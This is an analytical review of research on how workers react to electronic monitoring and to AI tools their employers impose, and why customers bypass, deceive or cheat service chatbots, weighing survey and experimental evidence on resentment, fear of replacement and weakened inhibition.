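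People who prefer software to a human observer may still prefer not to be monitored at all. In Raveendhran and Fast's fourth experiment, 82.4% of people who imagined a company without monitoring liked the situation there, compared with 47.4% of those who imagined monitoring by an algorithm and about 41% of those who imagined monitoring by a human. A person can also prefer the algorithm while thinking the employer has no right to watch, but neither team asked about that right separately.

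### Do people cheat more when someone is watching?

*Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) provides the evidence closest to actual rule-breaking. It begins with a survey of more than 100 US employees, some monitored by their employers and some not. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose.

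The survey can't show that monitoring caused any of this, as the researchers acknowledge. Employers with a theft problem have good reason to install cameras, and repetitive, badly paid jobs may attract both surveillance and misconduct. News coverage was less careful. Mellor (2022) claimed in the headline of *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* that monitored staff may "even steal more", but the theft finding comes from the survey.

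In the experiment, the team gave tasks to another 200 US employees and warned half of them that software would monitor their work. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and those who had been warned cheated more. Because the researchers chose whom to warn, existing dishonesty cannot explain the difference.

Monitored participants were also more likely to say that the authority figure overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring made people feel less responsible and so led them to do things they would otherwise consider immoral. But the shift in responsibility may have come after the cheating, because someone who has just cheated has a motive to blame the person in charge.

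Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring deters some specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers, when the employer can see the act and punish it. Participants in a one-off online or laboratory task have far less to lose than retail workers who expect to be fired if a camera catches them stealing, which may be why surveillance did not deter the participants. With so little at stake, a small drop in inhibition could be enough to change what they do. If so, the result applies best to misconduct that the monitoring does not really cover.

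Fair treatment weakened the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator dealt with participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored people who felt they had been treated justly were less likely to cheat. This gives Tyler's theory some support, but people denied the promised money may have cheated to get it back, not just because they thought less of the administrator. The study also had only 200 participants, so each combination of surveillance and treatment had about 50 people if the groups were equal in size.

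The result is also weaker evidence for resentment than it first appears. The team's explanation is that monitored people cheat because they feel less responsible for their actions, having handed responsibility to the watcher. Such people need not be angry with anyone. Thiel has also offered an interpretation in which workers do resent someone in particular. In Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022), he said that distrusted workers think "They don’t trust me, they don’t value me" and see no reason to do a good job.

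In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel said that the strongest reaction to monitoring is probably that people see their workplace as less just, because they feel they have less control and privacy. If so, an employer with a good reputation would lose some of the protection that reputation provides by introducing the software.

### Field experiments with real pay

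Two field experiments show how workers respond to monitoring in real jobs, where they have wages and habits at stake. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins. They monitored only the quality of the work and penalised mistakes, but they also recorded the students' punctuality and any theft.

Monitoring improved quality only when the financial incentives were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual whatever the incentives. It had no effect on theft, and about 10% of the students stole overall. The researchers conclude that workers retaliated for being distrusted.

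The accounting rule predicts more lateness, since monitoring the coins did not make lateness riskier. The theft finding is harder to explain by lost responsibility. If monitored workers leave morality to the watcher, they should also steal more, especially since they would gain more from stealing than from arriving late. Retaliation can account for both results if the grievance is mild. A mild grievance is enough to make some people turn up late, which is easy to excuse, but few people are so close to stealing that it would lead them to steal. A more mundane explanation is that students found the monitored job less pleasant and were in less of a hurry to get there.

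The second field experiment tested what happens when employees think they are being checked less. Daniel Nagin and three economists ran it at a US telemarketing company, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes the results. The company employed 768 people to ask for charitable donations by phone and paid bonuses for exceeding pledge targets, so callers could earn more by recording pledges that nobody had made. To prevent this, managers phoned a fraction of the donors and deducted unconfirmed pledges, or "bad calls", from the callers' totals. During the experiment, the company told callers about fewer bad calls than it had found, so that it seemed to be checking less than it was.

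Cheating rose, as simple self-interest predicts, but a substantial number of callers did not cheat more, even though it now looked safer. The researchers then surveyed callers about their attitude to the company, with statements such as "The company cares about me", and received 156 responses. Callers with below-median attitude scores had logged 79% more bad calls than those with a better opinion of the company.

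This is unusually good evidence that employees' views of their employer correlate with actual cheating for money. Every caller worked under the same bonus scheme, so a difference in the scheme cannot explain the gap. James Rebitzer, one of the economists, attributes it to reciprocity, since people who feel well treated find it less attractive to take advantage of their employer. He also warns that strict monitoring may erode this goodwill, but that a company is open to exploitation if it assumes everyone has a strong conscience.

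However, the attitude scores have the same weakness as the gig-work surveys. Attitudes were not assigned at random, and callers who had lost bonuses to the checks may have come to dislike the company for that reason. Only about a fifth of the workforce answered. Feeling that a company cares is also different from accepting its right to check on calls. A caller may think the checks are legitimate and still dislike the company over its pay.

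Cheating rose with less monitoring in the telemarketing study and with more monitoring in Thiel's. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the monitoring catches. The telemarketing company checked what callers were tempted to falsify and took the money back. When it seemed to be checking less, the expected cost of cheating fell, and the self-interested callers cheated more.

Employers can also influence conduct without changing the chance of detection. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) presents causal evidence, from gig workers doing a real task, that telling workers about an organisation's values, including its social and environmental responsibility, can reduce misconduct. Such a message gives workers no new reason to fear getting caught, so it probably works by strengthening their own inhibitions.

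### The average effect is small

Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples of employees and experimental participants. They compared people who were electronically monitored with people who were not, or people who reported more monitoring with people who reported less.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
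| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |

*Counterproductive behaviour* means voluntary acts that break an organisation's norms, from wasting time online to humiliating colleagues. It is broader than adversarial use, because most of these acts do not target the monitoring or any other system.

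A correlation of 0.09 means that monitoring and misconduct share less than 1% of their variation. If an employer monitored half of its staff, and half of all staff were frequent rule-breakers, about 55% of the monitored staff would be frequent rule-breakers, compared with 45% of the others. A gap of that size might well matter to an employer with a large workforce, but it does not suggest that surveillance turns most people against their employer.

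Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is larger than the average correlation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in more than a quarter of settings. This variation supports the idea that monitoring deters misconduct in some workplaces and provokes it in others, and it makes the average a poor guide to any particular workplace.

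The 0.09 is weak evidence that monitoring causes misconduct. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory. The rest mostly compared existing workplaces or workers, so some of the link could exist because employers monitor more when they already have a problem. Employees or their colleagues reported all of the misconduct, and embarrassed employees may have under-reported their own, which would tend to hide a real effect. Siegel and colleagues added misconduct to their study only after a reviewer suggested it. Half of all the studies they collected date from 2009 or earlier, so many concern call recording and keystroke counts rather than AI that judges people's work.

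The evidence on performance is firmer. The confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.03, which makes the gains employers hope for unlikely. Siegel and colleagues suggest that misconduct may cancel out some of the benefit. Workers may also focus on whatever the software measures and neglect the rest, which does the employer some harm even if nobody breaks a rule.

The meta-analyses do little to settle whether it helps to monitor workers for their development. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that organisations can expect more positive attitudes if they monitor more transparently and less invasively. But Siegel and colleagues had too few studies of misconduct to compare purposes. In their data on well-being, monitoring that gave workers feedback was more strongly linked to lower job satisfaction (−0.31, against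 −0.10 without feedback) and to stress (0.27, against −0.02). Those estimates rest on two and four samples, but they suggest an employer cannot make surveillance welcome just by showing workers their scores. Workers may reasonably doubt that feedback is for their benefit if a manager sees it too.

Schlund and Zitek warn that employers who call monitoring developmental and then use it to judge people may face a strong backlash. They also note that some systems, such as face recognition meant to catch misconduct, have no plausible developmental purpose. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, a later study by Siegel, König and Jörg, tests both purpose and employee participation, but it measures their effects on well-being. The claim that a developmental purpose makes people less likely to subvert monitoring still rests mainly on participants' willingness to quit an imagined job.

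## What workers do to AI tools they are told to use

An employer can monitor staff without their help, but an AI tool is of little use if staff ignore it or give it poor material. The best-known evidence that many do so on purpose comes from two surveys by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to large businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. According to Writer, 31% of employees in the 2025 survey and 29% in the 2026 one admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

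### What Writer counted as sabotage

Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025) contains the more detailed breakdown. It covers 800 employees and 800 executives at US companies with at least 100 staff, who answered in December 2024. Writer presented these acts as "employee retaliation":

| Act | Share of employees | Type of act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | Workaround, if the worker knew the rule |
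| Used AI tools the employer does not permit | 20% | Workaround, if the worker knew the rule |
| Knew of an AI security leak and did not report it | 16% | Failure to act |
| Tampered with performance metrics so that AI seemed to underperform | "1 out of 10", a figure Writer gave for the last four acts | Sabotage |
| Produced low-quality output on purpose | as above | Sabotage |
| Refused to use AI tools or outputs | as above | Avoidance |
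| Refused AI training | as above | Avoidance |

Only tampering with the metrics and producing bad output look like attempts to make AI fail, and Writer gave no separate figure for either. If a tenth of the 800 employees did *any* of the last four things, then at most about 10% (80 people) did either of these two, and some of those 80 may only have skipped a training course. If a tenth did *each* of the four, then 10% to 20% (80 to 160 people) tampered with metrics or produced bad output, depending on how many did both.

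Most of the 31% had pasted company information into an unapproved tool, since 27% of employees had done so and at most 4% were counted only for something else. Pasting a client list into a chatbot may harm the company, but it is an odd way to sabotage an AI strategy, because the worker is using AI more.

ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* describes a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, in which 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools. In the same poll, 58% of AI users had received no training on security or privacy risks. Some of them probably broke rules without knowing it, which would be careless rather than adversarial.

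The 2026 figure is harder to interpret. Writer (2026) surveyed 1,200 employees in the United States and Europe and reported that 29% had committed some form of sabotage. It gave three examples: entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. But Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. At least 6% of employees must therefore have done the first thing on Writer's list without being counted as saboteurs. The two figures may come from differently worded questions.

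Press coverage adds other acts to the 2026 list. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* mentions opting out of training and ignoring company guidelines, with tampering as an extreme case. Wilkins's *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won't Take Their Job* mentions workers who knowingly used poor AI output without fixing it. They may have wanted to discredit the AI, but workers with no grievance might also leave bad output unfixed to save time.

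Writer, which sells AI tools, has a commercial interest in reporting a high rate of sabotage. Its 2025 report suggested that better AI tools could address some of the reasons for sabotage, and its 2026 article follows the alarming figures with the returns its own customers get. This doesn't make the survey answers false, but it gives Writer a reason to group pasted documents, missed training and tampering under the dramatic label "sabotage".

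The surveys do not show a trend either. The fall from 31% to 29% could be due to chance, and the second survey covered more countries. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares 44% of Gen Z workers in 2026 with 41% a year earlier, but Writer's 2025 report gives the 41% for Gen Z alone in one place and for Gen Z and millennials together in others.

### Why they said they did it

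Writer asked the self-described saboteurs why they were working against their company's AI strategy. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (ITPro, Wilkins and Angelo, 2026) reported the reasons in the 2026 column below.

| Reason | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI diminishes my value or creativity | 33% | 26% |
| I don't want AI to take over my job | 28% | 30% |
| AI has too many security issues | 28% | 28% |
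| My company's AI tools are low-quality | 28% | – |
| AI adds to my workload | 24% | 20% |
| My company's AI strategy is poorly executed | 22% | 26% |
| AI is inherently biased and unethical | 20% | – |
| I don't like change | 17% | – |

The 2025 figures add up to 200%, so each person gave two reasons on average. In 2026, about 70% of admitted saboteurs of all ages did not choose fear for their jobs as a reason, although Angelo's and Wilkins's headlines both attribute the sabotage to that fear among young workers.

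None of the survey's eight reasons is that the employer had no right to impose AI. Workers who chose "biased and unethical" were judging the technology, and those who chose "poorly executed" were judging competence. Workers might have chosen "diminishes my value" because they felt wronged or because they take pride in writing well. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the conduct came from a belief that the deployment was illegitimate.

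Another answer in the 2025 survey counts against resentment as the main cause. Writer reported that 90% of employees were optimistic about their company's approach to generative AI. Even if the other 10% were all saboteurs, at least two-thirds of the 31% counted as saboteurs must have been optimistic about the strategy they were supposedly sabotaging.

Those people look more like keen users whose employers give them poor tools. In the same survey, 35% of employees paid for AI tools themselves because their employer did not provide the ones they wanted. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that more people use free public tools at work (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). Charles Radclyffe, the founder of a software company, told ITPro that workers often turn to unapproved AI because "the approved tools aren’t very good".

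However, Writer surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work. The survey may therefore exaggerate sabotage among ordinary users, and it excluded people who reject AI altogether, who may be the most resentful.

### What other surveys found

Independent surveys find that many workers quietly avoid AI. Omni Calculator (2026) surveyed 918 employed adults and found that 26% had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team, and 45% had skipped an AI tool and done the task by hand. Their most common reasons for limiting AI were pride in their own work (39%) and distrust of its accuracy (33%), and fear was rarely the reason. The leaders who pushed AI hardest were among the most likely to avoid it in secret, which is hard to explain as resentment of imposed AI.

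Software Finder got a different answer about fear when it surveyed 1,005 US workers, 45% of whom said that fear of becoming replaceable had made them less willing to use AI. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap, since people readily agree that a worry has influenced them but may not choose it as their main reason. Both findings could also be true of the same person, such as a translator who is proud of her work and worried that nobody will pay for it.

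The worry has some basis. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, which found that real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to other occupations after 2023, though employment did not fall. Lichtenberg also cites a literature review that found little evidence of economy-wide wage decline in most datasets, so most workers may not yet have suffered the losses they fear. But expecting a loss is enough to give a worker a selfish reason to keep AI out.

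Other claims of sabotage add little to Writer's figures. In September 2026, Jamie MacLennan of Telus Health, a workplace health company, told an audience in Sydney that its research was finding "a significant number of staff" who were sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) gives no percentage. MacLennan blamed employers who tell staff, especially younger staff, that AI will take their jobs.

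### Faked and inflated use

In Software Finder's survey, 13% of workers admitted pretending to use AI for tasks they did by hand. Macao News' *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI* reports a similar share in a survey by Howdy, a hiring platform. Three-quarters of Howdy's 1,047 respondents said their employer expected them to use AI.

Workers who fake their use of an AI tool mislead their employer but don't damage the tool itself. Managers see what looks like wide use and may renew the contract, cut staff or raise targets because of it. Only 6% of Software Finder's respondents thought their managers accurately understood how often staff used the tools.

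People also fake competence with AI, which is different from faking use of it. Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 2,037 working US adults by the software company WalkMe, in which 28.3% admitted feigning knowledge of AI at meetings, down from 45.2% a year earlier. Someone who bluffs in a meeting wants to look good to colleagues and may be willing to use the tool, so the fall does not show that faked use is declining too.

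Penalties for refusing AI are enough to explain faked use. According to Writer, 60% of executives plan to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. EMARKETER notes that only 27% of employees think refusing could get them fired. If more of them come to believe the threat, workers who still prefer to do a task by hand will have more reason to hide it. A strict mandate could therefore lead workers who avoid AI to pretend they use it, even if their opinion of the employer doesn't change.

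In inflated use, unlike faked use, workers do run the AI, but they don't need the result. When Amazon and Meta ranked staff by how much AI they used, staff reportedly gamed the rankings by running needless AI tasks.

A ranking also encourages more needless use than a fixed quota does. Suppose ten colleagues each run 50 useful AI tasks a week, and their manager questions whoever comes last. One of them adds ten needless tasks to be safe, and the others have to match or beat that. If they all end up at 100, their ranking is back where it started and the company is paying for 500 needless tasks a week. With a quota of 50 tasks, nobody would have had a reason to add any.

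A ranking produces growing, persistent effort to subvert a system even among people who have no grievance and only want to avoid coming last. This matters for the claim that resentful people try harder, because effort alone doesn't show resentment. People worried only about their rank would stop padding if the company dropped the ranking. Someone who wanted to punish the company could keep running up its bill well after they were safe from last place, or find another way to waste its money once the ranking was gone.

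### When workers become the training material

Some employers want staff to use AI and also to provide the expertise that would let AI agents do the same job. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) mentions executives who direct employees to train the agents intended to replace them.

In China, this demand became a public controversy in April 2026 after a project called Colleague Skill spread online. The program turns a worker's messages, documents and experience into instructions that an AI agent can follow. According to the South China Morning Post, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it on a whim in under four hours. Zhou wanted to save people from repetitive work and was thinking of colleagues who quit and leave unmaintained documents behind.

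Some employers adapted the idea for use on current staff. The counter-tool that strips the expertise from such documents appeared within a week of the project going viral, according to a Caixin story that Global Neighbours reposted. Using it against an employer's instructions counts as sabotage because it makes the AI perform worse.

The case comes closer to an argument about legitimacy than anything in the Writer surveys. In its report on the counter-tool, City News Service cites Chen Tianhao, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, who said that a worker's tacit knowledge should in principle belong to the individual, though clearer rules are needed to set the boundaries. On this view, an employer who demands the knowledge has no right to it, however good the resulting agent is.

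But workers who agree with Chen also have a job to protect, and the counter-tool serves both purposes. Employees who have already resigned would make a useful comparison because they have no job left to protect. If they still strip the expertise out of their handover documents, they probably object to the company taking it or want to hurt the company. Employers could also learn about current workers' motives from the terms they accept. A worker who hands over everything in return for a job guarantee was mainly afraid of replacement, while one who holds out for ownership or a share of the proceeds is disputing the employer's right to the expertise.

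### Leaders and the people under them

Workers who dislike AI blame senior leadership, anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, show. The AIDE Institute, which tracks how companies adopt AI, analysed reviews of S&P 500 companies from January 2024 to June 2026 and found 4,278 that discussed AI. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that employees who wrote negatively about AI gave senior leadership an average of 2.04 out of 5, against 3.34 from those who wrote positively. According to HR Dive, this gap was wider than the gaps in ratings for pay, culture or work-life balance.

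AIDE also compared how much companies talked about AI with how much they had put in place, judging by patents, job postings and annual reports.

| Type of company | Share of AI-related reviews that were negative |
| --- | --- |
| Talk ahead of implementation | 27.5% |
| Strong on both | 12.6% |
| Implementation ahead of talk | 7.2% |

Paul Cheek, AIDE's chief executive, concludes that employees punish the gap between what leaders say and what staff can see changing. This partly supports the resentment claim, because it suggests that workers blame leaders for a broken promise. But if their main grievance were being forced to use AI, we would expect the most complaints at companies that had put the most AI in place, and the quiet adopters instead had the fewest. However, a company can hold many AI patents without making its own staff use anything, so AIDE's measure may be a poor indicator of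 how much AI workers have to put up with.

The analysis covers only people who chose to write a review, and AIDE warns that it shows association, not cause. Someone who already despises the management may add AI to a list of complaints. Glassdoor's own report found that 25% of the reviews listing AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs, so some of the low leadership scores may be due to job cuts. The reviews also don't record whether the writers did anything to the AI.

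Keum and Wang compared leaders' opinions of AI with those of their staff, which AIDE did not do. They used more than 12 million Glassdoor reviews, in which job titles indicate seniority. Among people at the same company in the same year, senior employees wrote about AI more positively than junior ones. Senior staff connected it with business strategy and productivity, while junior staff connected it with careers, skills and relations at work. Keum and Wang also cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees said they were.

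Keum and Wang attribute the divide to position. Senior managers decide whether and how to deploy AI, and they benefit whether it helps their subordinates or replaces them. Junior employees have little say and face most of the risk. Resentment of imposed AI and fear of job loss would explain the divide equally well, because the employees with little say are also the ones most at risk. References to outsourcing follow a similar pattern, with senior staff more likely to list it among a company's good points. Since outsourcing threatens jobs without making anyone use a new tool, the similarity slightly favours the job-loss explanation.

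### Which acts fit resentment

Most of what Writer called sabotage can be explained without resentment. Poor official tools are a good explanation for the use of unapproved ones, especially since many workers pay for those themselves. Pride and doubts about accuracy explain much of the quiet return to working by hand. An employer that punishes non-use or ranks people by how much they use AI should expect faked and inflated use, probably even among staff who think the employer is entirely within its rights.

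Tampering with metrics, deliberately producing bad work, and stripping the expertise from documents meant for an AI agent are better candidates for subversion. A person who does these things wants the AI to fail, or at least to fail at replacing them. But each can also protect a job, because an employer who thinks the AI performs badly has a reason to keep the human. The surveys don't separate workers who want to retaliate from workers who want to stay employed. None of them randomly varied how employers introduced the AI, unlike the monitoring experiments, which randomly varied who was watching. The surveys also rely on workers admitting what they did, and their answers can differ from their actual behavior.

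An employer could test whether workers sabotage AI tools because they fear being replaced or because they object to being forced to use them. Before a rollout, it could guarantee jobs to some teams while leaving the mandate unchanged. If fear of replacement drives the sabotage, it should fall in those teams. If workers object to the mandate, most of the sabotage should continue, unless they take the guarantee as a sign of respect and see the whole rollout as fairer. To check for that, the employer would have to ask staff beforehand whether they think it has the right to require AI at all.

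## Why customers bypass, deceive and abuse service bots

Customers subvert service bots for different reasons. Those who bypass a bot usually want a problem solved, those who deceive it usually want money, and those who swear at it may gain nothing. Counting all of these acts as hostility to imposed AI would exaggerate the resentment. Fear of replacement, which complicates the evidence on workers, isn't a factor here because customers have no job to lose to a company's bot.

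### Getting past the bot

For *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people to recall a recent customer service episode. The chatbots these people remembered answered quickly but often failed.

| What customers recalled | Chatbot | Human agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Got the request resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
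| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.2 | 3.1 |

When a bot fails, the customer still has to queue for a human and has wasted the time spent on the bot. If the queue is the same length either way, starting with the bot saves time on average only when

time with the bot < chance that the bot succeeds × (queue + time with a human).

Suppose it takes ten minutes to queue for a human and deal with them, and the bot succeeds 38% of the time. Trying the bot first saves time on average if it takes less than 3.8 minutes. If it takes five, a customer who goes straight to a human is just being sensible.

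Kagan and colleagues then tested whether people avoid bots that would save them time. In their first experiment, 597 participants each made 33 choices between two channels. One channel had a queue, followed by a human agent who always solved the problem. The other began at once with a bot that might fail, in which case the participant had to queue for a human. The researchers varied the bot's success rate, its speed and the queue after a failure. Participants then sat through three of their choices, picked at random, before they could collect a fixed payment, so a bad choice made them wait longer.

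If every stage lasts 20 seconds, the human channel takes 40 seconds. The bot channel takes 20 seconds plus another 40 whenever the bot fails, so it averages 30 seconds at a 75% success rate and 50 seconds at 25%. Someone who only wanted to finish quickly would have picked the bot in half of the choices, but participants picked it much less often. In the choices where the bot was faster on average, they picked it 10 to 70 percentage points less often than they would have if they had cared only about saving time.

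To find out why, the researchers gave other participants the same choices with parts of the situation removed. One group chose between two unnamed channels, with no mention of a bot or a human. Another group also saw unnamed channels, but the second channel always had two stages, which removed the uncertainty. This group chose the two-stage channel only about 4.4 times in 11, while people trying only to save time would have chosen it 5.5 times. The group that faced uncertainty chose it even less often. Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance *gatekeeper aversion*. People will accept a longer average wait to avoid a first stage that may fail and pass them on.

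Telling participants that the first stage was a bot made less difference, lowering the share who chose it by up to 10 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant only when the waits were long. In two preliminary tests where the bot and the human gave identical service, about half of participants chose the human (56 of 113 and 49 of 100). Dislike of algorithms therefore seems to add to gatekeeper aversion mainly when waits are long. Simple labels may understate that dislike, which grew slightly in a later experiment where real research assistants played the human agents.

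In another experiment, showing participants each channel's average total wait raised the share who chose the bot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. People who resented the bot would have had little reason to switch on learning that it was quicker. However, participants had no history with the imaginary company and no reason to think it was saving money at their expense. The experiments show that people avoid bots even without a grievance, but real customers may also have one.

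The participants could also choose between a bot and a human, so the experiments measured avoidance. They can't show how hard people would work to reach a human if that option were taken away.

In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 business and individual customers, 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI for customer service offer access to a human. Gartner sells research and advice to customer service managers, among others, so it has an interest in telling them that their bots need redesigning. The survey gives little sign of general hostility to AI. Half of the customers said generative AI made their interactions easier. In their most recent service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot.

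Customers unwilling to use AI for service most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds. Gatekeeper aversion would produce this answer, because an easy switch makes it less of a burden when the bot fails. People who thought the company had no right to put a bot in their way might give the same answer. Gartner's Eric Keller warns that customers forced through several failed AI interactions are more likely to avoid the tool in future.

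### What customers think the bot is for

Some of the dislike involves blame. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, studied real interactions between people and bots in the laboratory and the field. People rated service from a bot lower than identical service from a human. The researchers attribute this to a belief that firms automate for their own benefit, for example to cut costs. *Service bots turn off customers even when they work as well as humans* (University of Alberta, 2023) reports that ratings fell when people thought they were dealing with a bot, whether or not they were.

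Castelo and colleagues found that customers rated identical service lower when a bot provided it. Poor service can't explain that difference, so the finding is better evidence of a grievance than most customer surveys provide. It doesn't show that customers think the company has no right to use the bot. It also doesn't show that they would act against the bot, because the researchers measured ratings, and an unhappy customer may do nothing worse than leave a bad review.

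*The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use* (McGuire, De Cremer and colleagues, 2023) found that prospective customers judged an organisation less ethical if it did not disclose its chatbot. The paper's other three experiments covered how nondisclosure affected employees' wish to leave and their job prospects. None of the experiments tested whether people who disapproved would then mislead the bot or try to break it.

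Customers sometimes judge a company less harshly because it used a bot. Researchers at CUHK Business School in Hong Kong found that people rated a service less negatively when a chatbot refused their request than when a human did. If people generally resented having to deal with bots, a refusal from one should have made them angrier.

### Why people are less honest with a bot

In experiments, people are more willing to cheat an AI agent than a human employee. This difference appears when the company has done nothing wrong, so it is the best evidence that customers may cheat bots because they feel less inhibited with them, rather than because they resent them.

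One explanation is reduced guilt. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found across four studies that people expect to feel less guilty about cheating an AI or a robot than a person, which makes them more inclined to do it. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the misconduct. The studies also ruled out several other explanations, including the belief that a machine is worse at catching cheats, so the difference lies in people's inhibition and not in the penalty they expect.

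In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026) propose a different explanation: people don't expect a bot to think badly of them. They call the expectation of being morally evaluated *perceived social judgement*. They measured it by asking participants to rate how much they would worry about the agent thinking badly of them, which is close to measuring fear of losing face.

In the pilot study, participants read about Sam, an airline passenger who had lost luggage worth £500 and could claim up to £1,500 without proof. They guessed how much Sam would ask for. In the main experiments, people imagined that a service agent had mistakenly taken £200 too much off the price of a laptop, and said whether they would keep the money.

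| Experiment | People | Measure | Human agent | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 94 | Expected claim for a £500 loss | £726 | £807 |
| Study 1 | 128 | Intention to keep the £200 (1–7) | 4.74 | 5.41 |
| Study 3 | 196 | Intention to keep the £200 (1–7) | 4.46 | 4.94 |

The differences in the pilot and Study 1 only just reach statistical significance, and the difference in Study 3 does not (p = 0.070). When participants in Study 3 had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, the type of agent made no significant difference. Study 2, with 241 people, also found a stronger intention to keep the money when the agent was an AI, but its published figures can't be right, because a mean of 6.56 with a standard deviation of 2.53 is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7.

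Private gain appears to motivate people more than dealing with a bot does. Participants expected Sam to overstate the loss by £226 to a human employee, and by £81 more to an AI. People also leaned towards keeping the laptop discount whoever had made the mistake.

The evidence that people feel less judged by a bot is stronger than the evidence that they cheat it more. In Study 3 by Espartel and colleagues, the average score for feeling judged was above 3 with the human agent and below 1.7 with the AI. Asking people to write beforehand about a time they had feared someone's judgement did not narrow the gap. Espartel and colleagues conclude that reminders about being judged don't work unless people believe the agent can judge them.

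The guilt and judgement explanations are largely compatible. Espartel and colleagues suggest that reduced guilt may follow from not feeling judged. In their abstract, they say they rejected anticipated guilt as an explanation, but they report no measure of it. They did test a sense of entitlement and *moral disengagement*, the excuses people make to suspend their usual standards, and neither explained their results.

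Moral disengagement may still matter in other comparisons. *Unethical consumer behavior following artificial intelligence agent encounters* (Lei, Xie and Peng, 2025) compared two kinds of AI in one field study and four experiments. People behaved worse towards an AI in a servant role than towards one in a partner role, and moral disengagement explained the difference. Since both agents were AI, the absence of a human cannot account for this result.

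None of these explanations requires a grievance. Suppose a customer gains 4 units by overstating a claim and faces an expected penalty of 2. If inhibition adds 3 when a human handles the claim, the customer stays honest (4 < 2 + 3). If it adds only 1.5 when a bot does, the customer overstates the claim (4 > 2 + 1.5) without wanting to retaliate against anyone. An audit that raises the expected penalty to 3 would keep the customer honest with the bot (4 < 3 + 1.5).

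Espartel and colleagues found some evidence that an audit can deter dishonesty when people's own inhibitions are weak. Feeling less judged led to dishonest intentions mainly among people who both cared less about being moral and thought the company would not find out. This evidence is thin, since the confidence interval for the combined effect (−0.58 to −0.01) barely excludes zero. In a simpler analysis, the extra dishonesty towards the AI was about the same whether or not the company audited its discounts.

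Unlike resentment, weak inhibition also gives customers who plan to pad a claim a reason to prefer the bot, because lying to it is easier. Customers who resent the bot have a reason to get past it, so a company that counts both groups as opposition to its bot would be combining people who want opposite things. If weak inhibition fully explains the cheating, customers who chose the bot should cheat it as readily as those who had no alternative.

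Most of this research also studies behavior that is only marginally adversarial. A customer who says nothing about a mistaken discount profits from an error but didn't cause it. Overstating a loss is more clearly adversarial, because the customer gives the system false information to get money the company doesn't owe.

### When the algorithm has treated the customer unfairly

The studies of guilt and judgement vary who the customer deals with. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead varied whether the customer had a grievance, which makes the experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* more relevant to resentment. They randomly assigned people on a Chinese research platform to two groups, only one of which imagined that a business's AI agent had discriminated against them. Both groups then said whether they would take advantage of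 the business.

In the first two experiments, the temptation was to stay silent about an AI's mistake in the customer's favour, such as a restaurant bill of 220 that should have been 260. In the last two, it was to use an expired coupon in a shopping mall, which counts as gaming.

| Experiment | People | Intention, after discrimination (1–7) | Intention, no discrimination (1–7) | Expected guilt, after discrimination | Expected guilt, no discrimination |
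| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Restaurant bill | 196 | 3.46 | 2.28 | 4.69 | 5.52 |
| 2. Hotel | 203 | 3.38 | 2.61 | 4.46 | 5.50 |
| 3. Expired coupon | 224 | 3.21 | 1.71 | 5.05 | 6.15 |
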